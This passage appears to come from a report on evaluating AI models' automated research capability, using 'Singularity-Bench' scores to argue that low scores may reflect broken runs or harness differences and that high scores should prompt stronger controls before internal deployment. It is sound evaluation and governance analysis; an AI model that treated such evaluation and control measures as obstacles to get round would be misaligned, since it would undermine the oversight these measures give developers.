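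A low score may reflect a broken run. In Singularity-Bench, eight of the 66 submissions failed outright. Scores also depend heavily on the harness around the builder. MiniMax M3 has an index of 0.61 in Claude Code and 0.22 in Codex, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 0.49 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex. Before a company treats a low score as reassuring, it should repeat the run, try another harness and read the logs to find out why the model failed. Otherwise it may clear a model that needed only a small repair to score higher.

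A high score is good evidence that the model can do engineering tasks that are specified for it, so the company should find out whether it can also do the work that the benchmark leaves out. The company could run shadow evaluations or measure how much time the model saves researchers. If the threshold concerns the speed of progress, no benchmark score can show by itself that the model has crossed it, because that speed also depends on how much computing power the company has and how it uses the model.

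However, a company can measure a doubling in the speed of progress only after its researchers have used a model for months, and safeguards should be in place before then. A benchmark takes a few days and can be run before the company first uses the model internally, so a high score is more useful as a reason to strengthen controls and investigate further than as proof that a threshold has been crossed.
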